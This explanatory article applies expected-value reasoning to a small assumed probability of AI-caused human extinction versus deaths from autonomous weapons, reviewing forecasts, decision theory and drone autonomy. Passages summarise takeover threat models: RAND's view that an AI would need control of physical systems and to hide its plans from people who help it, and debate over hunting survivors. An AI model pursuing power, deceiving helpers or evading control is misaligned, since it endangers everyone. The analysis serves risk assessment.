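# Very small probabilities of AI catastrophe and more probable harms from autonomous weapons: how expected-value comparisons work

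## What does an expected-value comparison measure?

Expected value is a method for comparing uncertain outcomes. A person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Economists, philosophers and government agencies use it to rank risks that differ in both size and likelihood. One dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) is over how to weigh a very small chance, say 0.001%, that advanced AI destroys humanity against far smaller but far more probable harms, such as deaths from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The 0.001% is an assumption for the sake of argument.

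### The formula

Suppose an option has *n* possible outcomes. Write *p* for the probability of each outcome and *v* for its value. The expected value of the option is then:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the list has to include the outcomes in which nothing happens.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an example with two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of A is 1 × 1 = 1 life, and the expected value of B is (0.01 × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 10 lives. By this measure B is ten times as good, even though a donor who picks it has a 99% chance of saving no one.

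The expected value of 10 is only a weight for ranking Charity B against other options. It doesn't predict how many people B will save, which will be either 1,000 or none.

The same calculation can be used to find the break-even probability, the chance of success *p* at which B has the same expected value as A. Solving p × 1,000 = 1 gives 0.1%, so B has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 0.1%. A larger stake can always offset a lower probability. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people again has an expected value of ten lives, and so does a 0.001% chance of saving a million. The formula puts no limit on this trade-off, which is the source of the problems that philosophers call fanaticism and Pascal's mugging.

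Harms work the same way with the sign reversed. A 0.001% chance of a million deaths has an expected loss of ten deaths, the same as ten certain deaths.

### What a probability of 0.001% means

A probability for a roulette wheel summarises a long record of spins, but no such record exists for AI destroying humanity. Expected-value reasoning is still possible because theorists often interpret a probability as a person's degree of belief, or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that this interpretation is optional, so one could also use objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

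Credences are less mysterious than they may sound, since choices reveal them. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on this idea in 1954, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. If someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she thinks the first event more likely. By that test, a credence of 0.001% in some event means that she would as soon stake the prize on it as on the draw of one marked ticket from 100,000. (With extinction the prize has to be imaginary, as no winner would be left to collect it.)

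Two well-informed people can agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still correctly calculate different expected values, because they assign it very different probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists debate threats to humanity with superforecasters, generalists selected for accurate records on shorter-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's view.

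A probability of 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, which is 10⁻⁵ or 0.00001 as a decimal. Dropping the percent sign and entering 0.001 overstates the risk a hundredfold. The probability is roughly that of a fair coin landing heads sixteen or seventeen times in a row. It is also close to the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century, which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports as an estimated 1 in 120,000. But astronomers arrived at that figure by tracking the paths of 95% of such asteroids, and nobody can do the equivalent for AI.

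People judge very small probabilities badly, partly because the format sways them. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants saw the same risks in several formats. Compared with a percentage, "x in 100" raised the perceived risk by 11 percentage points, "x in 1,000" by 13 and "1 in x" by 30. The effect could be weaker at 1 in 100,000, because the smallest risk tested was 0.1%, a hundred times larger, and the gap between formats may already have been narrowing at that level. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for risks below 1%, and advises against comparing "1 in x" figures that have different denominators.

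Another difficulty is that most people hear both 0.1% and 0.001% as "tiny", although for the same harm the first carries a hundred times the expected loss of the second. Even professionals have no reliable way to get people to distinguish such numbers. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

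### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The phrase "destroys humanity" also needs pinning down, since researchers use three different terms for disasters on this scale.

The narrowest definition of catastrophe is extinction, meaning that no humans are left. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so what matters is premature extinction. She adds that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by intelligent and sentient successors need not be a catastrophe.

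An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Greaves gives examples of such a loss in which people survive. A nuclear war could reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime could use technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can support.

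A global catastrophe is usually defined by the number of deaths over a short period, but the threshold varies considerably. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of deaths equal to 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. The main forecasting studies use a version of the 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

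These categories overlap but are not the same. Humanity could lose a tenth of its population and recover fully, which would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed far fewer than a tenth of people. In the tournament that Karger described, experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people. The superforecasters gave 1% and 9%. A forecast of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people therefore cannot be used as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which most naturally means extinction.

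### Expected value and expected utility

So far, the value of an outcome has been a count of lives. Decision theorists usually use utility instead, a number that measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome. They calculate the probability-weighted sum in the same way and call it expected utility.

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic reason for measuring outcomes by their value to the person instead of by the amount of money. In his example, a lottery ticket offers a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing, so its expected value in money is 10,000 ducats. It makes sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

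The gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She scores being wet at 0, being dry but encumbered at 5, and being dry and unencumbered at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

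A plain count makes the deaths of eight billion people eight million times as bad as the deaths of 1,000. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths would give it more weight than that, and someone who thinks the badness of a very large loss grows more slowly than the number of deaths would give it less. They agree that extinction is the worse outcome, but they may disagree about whether a small chance of it is worse than a larger chance of 1,000 deaths.

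If utility measures one person's preferences, it is hard to use in public decisions, because different people's utilities have no common unit and there is no obvious way to add Alice's to Bob's. Counting lives avoids this problem but requires the moral assumption that every death counts equally.

### Why maximise at all?

One of the two standard arguments for choosing the option with the highest expected value or utility appeals to the long run. By the law of large numbers, when someone repeats the same gamble many times and the trials are independent, the average result per trial is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. If 1,000 donors each back a separate project like Charity B, about ten of the projects will succeed and save about 10,000 people in total, whereas Charity A would have saved 1,000. The argument requires many trials, because with only ten donors there is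 still a 90% chance that nobody is saved.

This argument is weak for an event that can happen only once. Critics already object that people choose a career or a spouse too few times for averages to mean much. Extinction is a more extreme case because no later gains can make up for it and nobody is left to average over. A defender might reply that a society takes thousands of different gambles, and that these average out even if each is unique. That is reasonable when the stakes are of similar size, but not when one possible loss is bigger than all the others put together, because the total then depends almost entirely on whether that loss occurs.

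Deaths from autonomous weapons are closer to the casino case because attacks recur. The expected number of deaths per year is therefore at least a rough guide to the yearly average. The estimate is rough because deaths cluster in wars, and the simple form of the law of large numbers requires independent trials.

The other argument does not need repetition. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version there are four:

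- **Completeness:** of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

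They proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if she can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Anyone who chooses otherwise breaks at least one of the conditions, whether she makes one decision or many.

The strength of the argument depends on the conditions. A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each trade from A to B to C and back to A, and would end up where she started with less money.

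Continuity is more contentious. Many people would risk death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, yet they feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. Anyone who holds that no ordinary benefit could justify any risk of extinction, however small, has to reject continuity.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to the independence axiom. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a draw from 100 tickets of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a draw in which 33 of 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400. The two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option a person picks. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain money in the first choice to prefer the 34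 tickets in the second, and no utility function fits the usual pair of answers. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people or the axiom is at fault.

Accepting all four conditions commits a person only to maximising the expected value of some utility function, which need not be a count of lives. The function could give each additional death less or more weight as the toll rises, so using expected deaths as the measure requires a separate moral premise.

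### What a comparison has to fix first

A probability of catastrophe has no definite meaning without a time period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid. A risk of 0.001% per year adds up to about 0.1% over a century, so comparing one year of drone deaths with a century of extinction risk would skew the result.

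Anyone making the comparison must also state whose lives count. The loss from extinction could include only the people alive when it happens, or also everyone who would otherwise have lived later, which could make the total vastly larger.

Finally, the comparison may cover each whole risk or only the part that some action would remove (the marginal risk reduction). These two measures can rank the dangers differently, because the larger expected loss may be one that nobody knows how to reduce.

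## Where does a figure like 0.001% come from, and how reliable is it?

Nobody can measure the probability that AI will destroy humanity, so every published figure is somebody's judgement. Most estimates for this century are hundreds of times higher than 0.001%. Some forecasters give figures that low for extinction within a few years, and the most sceptical groups' estimates are close to 0.001% per year.

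### What experts forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, it asked about the risk of a global catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median estimates in the slow scenario were 0.08% for 2030, 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100. In the rapid scenario they were 1%, 5% and 10%. Someone who is unsure how fast AI will improve should arrive at an estimate between the slow and rapid figures.

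In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every possible cause of disaster. Others thought the non-AI dangers were substantial. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

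Experts and superforecasters think a much smaller AI disaster is more likely than not. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The two sides of the comparison overlap a little, because a disaster involving autonomous weapons would also count as an AI disaster.

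Such forecasts can sound deadlier than they are when financial losses alone can count as a catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, so a year of very costly cybercrime could qualify without any deaths.

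### The 2022 tournament

For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the panel's published highlights give only the experts' medians. Superforecasters answered a similar question in the tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for disasters that AI causes:

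| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. On that definition, the superforecasters' figure for 2100 is 380 times the assumed 0.001%, and the experts' is 3,000 times. But the superforecasters' figure for 2030 is a tenth of the assumed 0.001%.

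The table also allows a rough estimate of extinction risk from the 2026 forecasts. The AI experts of 2022 thought extinction by 2100 was a quarter as likely as a global catastrophe. If that ratio still holds, the 2026 medians imply an extinction risk of about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. For 2030 the ratios were much smaller, about one in 17 for the experts and one in 100 for the superforecasters. Applying them to the 2026 slow-progress figure of 0.08% gives an extinction risk between 0.001% and 0.005%. One group's ratio needn't hold for another, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the time horizon.

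The tournament's organisers couldn't check forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and their figure for a global catastrophe by 2030 was exactly 0.001%. Better forecasters may worry less, but this group was only 16 people, and the superforecasters owed their high scores mainly to predicting one another. They are also a small community whose members have discussed such questions for years.

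The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

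More worryingly, the same discussion reports that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. People may think of numbers from 1 to 99 when they see a percent sign, and of lotteries when they see "1 in x". An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would turn an estimate of 1% into 0.001%.

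### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figure in this debate, 5%, comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a general question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question set no date and also covered outcomes in which everyone survives, so the 5% can't be read as the chance of extinction this century.

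Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that the wording itself inflates the danger. A very different question gave a very different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them openly what worried them most. Few seemed concerned about an existential threat, as the team explains in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

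The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about something that is already happening. Answers to the open-ended question are good evidence of what researchers worry about, but not of the probabilities they would give.

Estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience was not a random sample, because its members had chosen to come to a talk about AI catastrophe.

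### How good is the track record?

Some evidence on accuracy comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which later scored the 2022 tournament's participants on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and substantially better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

This weakens one reason for preferring the lower forecasts, that superforecasters have better records. It also suggests that the 2022 risk figures may be too low, since participants tied them to AI progress. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who had given a median extinction risk of 0.225% by 2100 raised it to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. However, none of the 38 questions could test forecasts of extinction itself, and a forecaster who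 misjudged the pace of AI progress could still be right about that risk.

Some critics think such forecasts have no value. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk calls a probability of AI doom "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that weather forecasts are based on physics and long records, while extinction forecasts have neither. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She adds that the researchers who ran the 2023 survey warned that their respondents showed signs of being inaccurate forecasters.

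She is right that data are missing, and averaging many hunches doesn't supply any. But the 2025 check showed that some people's judgement is better than the public's on related questions. Her criticism applies equally to low figures, because if 10% is a hunch, 0.001% is too and needs just as much support.

### Who gives very low figures, and why?

Public figures' views of the risk range from near certainty to no concern. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

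Axios reports that LeCun considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This ranking is hard to turn into a number. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 4% and of extinction from them at 0.074%. Depending on which of these LeCun has in mind, his remark would fit 1% as well as 0.001%.

Hadshar lists one explicit estimate below 0.001%, from Fodor, who put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 0.0005%. Organised groups of sceptics give higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week debate in 2023 between eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the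 concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of the sceptics considered even their own figure worryingly high.

Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 0.12% comes to about 0.0016% per year, and the best-scoring superforecasters' 0.088% to about 0.0011%. So 0.001% is a fair summary of informed scepticism if it means the risk in one year, but as a figure for the whole century it is about a hundredth of these groups' forecasts.

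Both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

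The concerned group also put weight on long chains of reasoning, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict anything and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. Hadshar describes an estimate of this kind by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He multiplied a 65% chance that powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build and a 65% chance that some deployed systems seek power in very damaging ways. The product is about 14%, and further steps bring the chance of an existential catastrophe to 5%.

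The most concrete argument for a low figure is that killing everyone is physically difficult. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's search for a way an AI could do it, setting aside whether it would want to.

Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too dispersed for the blasts to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could approach 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the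 poles, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had extinction as a goal, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its plans, and kept operating after society collapsed. They did not rule out extinction, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of these abilities, perhaps by accident.

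Teams in the 2022 tournament made similar points. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that an AI would gain nothing by hunting them down. Another expected the world's militaries to attack an AI that was trying to take over supply chains. Forecasters on the other side replied that an advanced AI could develop weapons nobody has thought of. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, adds in its reply *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI which had taken control would have no need to hurry and could spend centuries killing the people who were left.

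The reply is strong against the argument about remote tribes, because isolation protects people only while nobody is looking for them. It is weaker against the argument about militaries, because it assumes the AI has already won. Physical difficulty is a much better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt existential catastrophe in general. If people survived in the Sahara, humanity would not be extinct, but its collapse might still be permanent.

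Another reason for a low figure is doubt that AI can improve itself without human help. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that existing systems can improve some of the methods they use to learn. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its own underlying language model. But he sees a large gap between improving components under human direction and a self-sustaining process, and compares it to the gap between making the molecules of life and assembling a living cell. If he is right, sudden runaway self-improvement is less likely. People could still use AI to build weapons, though, which doesn't require self-improvement.

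### Why do language models agree on 10%?

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) posed the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the human researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

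This close agreement is less impressive because the models did not reach it separately. They learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Developers' choices in training could also push the answers together. Kauk therefore does not treat the answers as independent judgements.

Under a standard formula, the average of *n* equally reliable estimates is only as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates, where *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. If *r* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the average of 241 models' estimates is as informative as about two independent ones (241 / 121). Adding thousands more models would not raise that number above two.

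Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, with a typical model's answer rising from 7.0% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but a higher upper end of their range. These patterns might reflect some real understanding, or more capable models might have absorbed different parts of the same debate. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates.

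### When a tiny estimate is too low

An expert who calculates a very small risk usually does so on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much can depend on this assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

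The bar means "given", so P(X | A) is the risk if the argument is sound. A safety report gives only this number, so the reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is wrong and the risk in that case.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The first term is almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 0.001%. The total is therefore about 0.001%, ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. (Ord and colleagues' own example uses a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, which gives a total of about one in a million.)

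A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Mistakes in calculation are common too. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Sometimes the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

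Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for one collider in New York put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year, based partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

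In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety does not mean that the danger is real.

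Some probability estimates are so small that the chance of an error in the reasoning behind them is far larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Changing that number to 10⁻²⁰ would make no practical difference to the total probability of disaster, which would still depend on the chance that the physics was wrong.

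The correction matters only for very low estimates. An extra 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001%, but turns 10% into 10.001%. The table shows the minimum total risk for different values of the two unknowns, even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound:

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if wrong: 0.1% | Risk if wrong: 1% | Risk if wrong: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
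| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Arguments about what a future AI could or couldn't do are much less secure than those in particle physics, so the bottom row seems more appropriate than the top one. Someone who relies on a single argument, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, will struggle to defend 0.001% for the century.

Several independent arguments could justify a figure like 0.001%. Suppose someone has three reasons for thinking humanity is safe: an AI would have no motive to kill everyone, people would stop it if it tried, and remote communities would survive anyway. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the risk of extinction is 10% when all three are wrong and zero otherwise, the total risk is 0.00125%, or about 0.001%. But the arguments may well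 not be independent, since an AI capable enough to outwit the world's militaries might also be able to find every remote village. If the three arguments are either all right or all wrong, the total risk is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, which is 400 times as high.

### When a high estimate should come down

Speculative estimates can also be too high, especially when people notice them because they are high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly nothing, and an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three will average about 0.85, or about 1.5 if there are ten projects. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

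Someone who surveys dozens of possible threats and concentrates on the one with the largest estimated expected loss is in the same position, as is a reader who hears mostly about the most alarming forecasts. The problem is worse when the estimates are less reliable, so it affects estimates for AI catastrophe more than those for deaths from existing weapons, at least some of which can be counted.

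The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should do this with estimates of how much good a charity does instead of taking them literally. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is:

prior + *w* × (estimate − prior), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

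Here *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *e* is that of the error in the estimate. If the estimate is precise, *w* is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes, but if it is very unreliable, *w* is close to 0 and the estimate moves nearly all the way to the prior.

Probabilities of catastrophe range over many powers of ten, so it makes sense to apply the formula to the exponents. Suppose a sceptic's prior is centred on 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. She then reads an argument for a risk of 10%, or 10⁻¹, and thinks the typical error of such an argument is two powers of ten. Then *w* is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the adjusted exponent is −5 + 0.2 × 4 = −4.2, or about 0.006%. If she thought the typical error was only half a power of ten, *w* would be 0.8 and the result about 1.6%.

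The 0.006% is the middle of her adjusted range, but an expected-value calculation requires the average. The higher probabilities in the range pull the average up to about 0.05%, roughly eight times the middle value and fifty times her original 0.001%. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer was likewise more than three times the median.

The choice of prior is also open to dispute. The prior should be low if the relevant history is that of new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, but much higher if it is that of less intelligent species meeting more intelligent ones. The participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about which history to use, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

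Adjusting for flawed arguments and adjusting for noisy estimates both move a number towards what a person would believe without the argument that produced it, so a figure of one in a billion goes up and a speculative 10% goes down. Extremely high estimates also fall. If there is a 10% chance that Yampolskiy's 99.99% rests on a flawed argument, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the total drops to about 91%.

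Neither adjustment should be made twice. A calculated risk for a collider needs correcting because it leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. A superforecaster's 0.38% may already include both a low starting point and an allowance for being wrong, so shrinking it further could count the same doubt again.

### What a credence of 0.001% requires

The same reasoning can be used to test the assumed figure of 0.001%. Suppose someone is nearly sure that the sceptics are right, and thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe this century is zero if they are. She gives a small credence to the concerned group's estimate of 20%. Her overall estimate of the risk is that credence multiplied by 20%. To keep it at 0.001%, she can give the concerned group's view a credence of at most 1 in 20,000.

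She might reply that the concerned group exaggerates the danger even if its basic argument is sound. If she puts the risk in that case at 1%, her 0.001% estimate leaves room for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is sound. She would still need to be 99.9% confident that it is unsound, which is a lot of confidence when eight weeks of debate barely changed either side's views.

Some decision rules avoid relying on a single probability, but an expected-value comparison needs one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert judgements are the only option when a choice can't be avoided, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it exploded in 1986 had no large statistical trials either.

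## How much harm do autonomous weapons do now, and how much might they do?

Forecasters have no past cases of AI causing human extinction, but autonomous weapons have reportedly killed about five people across two occasions. Drones of all kinds probably kill around 100,000 people a year, but human operators choose most of the targets. The comparison depends on how many deaths autonomy adds, and estimating that number takes some guesswork.

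### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

By definition, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. A long-range drone that flies to coordinates typed in before launch has no pilot, but a person chose its target. (Read literally, the definition might also cover a landmine, but disputes about AI weapons concern machines that recognise what they attack.)

Remotely piloted drones are at one end of the range. The operator watches video from the drone and steers it into the target over a radio link or fibre-optic cable. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, contrasts these with drones that use AI only for the "last mile". The pilot still selects the target, and software steers the drone through the final stretch of the attack. Russia and Ukraine have both put this guidance into several drone models. Until recently, it was the only use of machine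 vision at scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's investigation for the New York Times.

Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes more autonomous drones that can navigate on their own, keep going under jamming and complete the strike, though a person must still choose the target. The Bumblebee, from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot. Soldiers who use it say its AI helps to pick out a particular target, lock on and follow it to impact, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Stopping the development is no longer possible", 2026). Whether such a drone counts as autonomous depends on how its crew is using it.

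In the most autonomous drones, the software selects the target. People still decide where the drone goes and what kinds of object it should attack, so even full autonomy is a matter of degree. Instructing a drone to destroy propane tanks at a particular petrol station leaves much less to the software than instructing it to destroy anything military in a given area.

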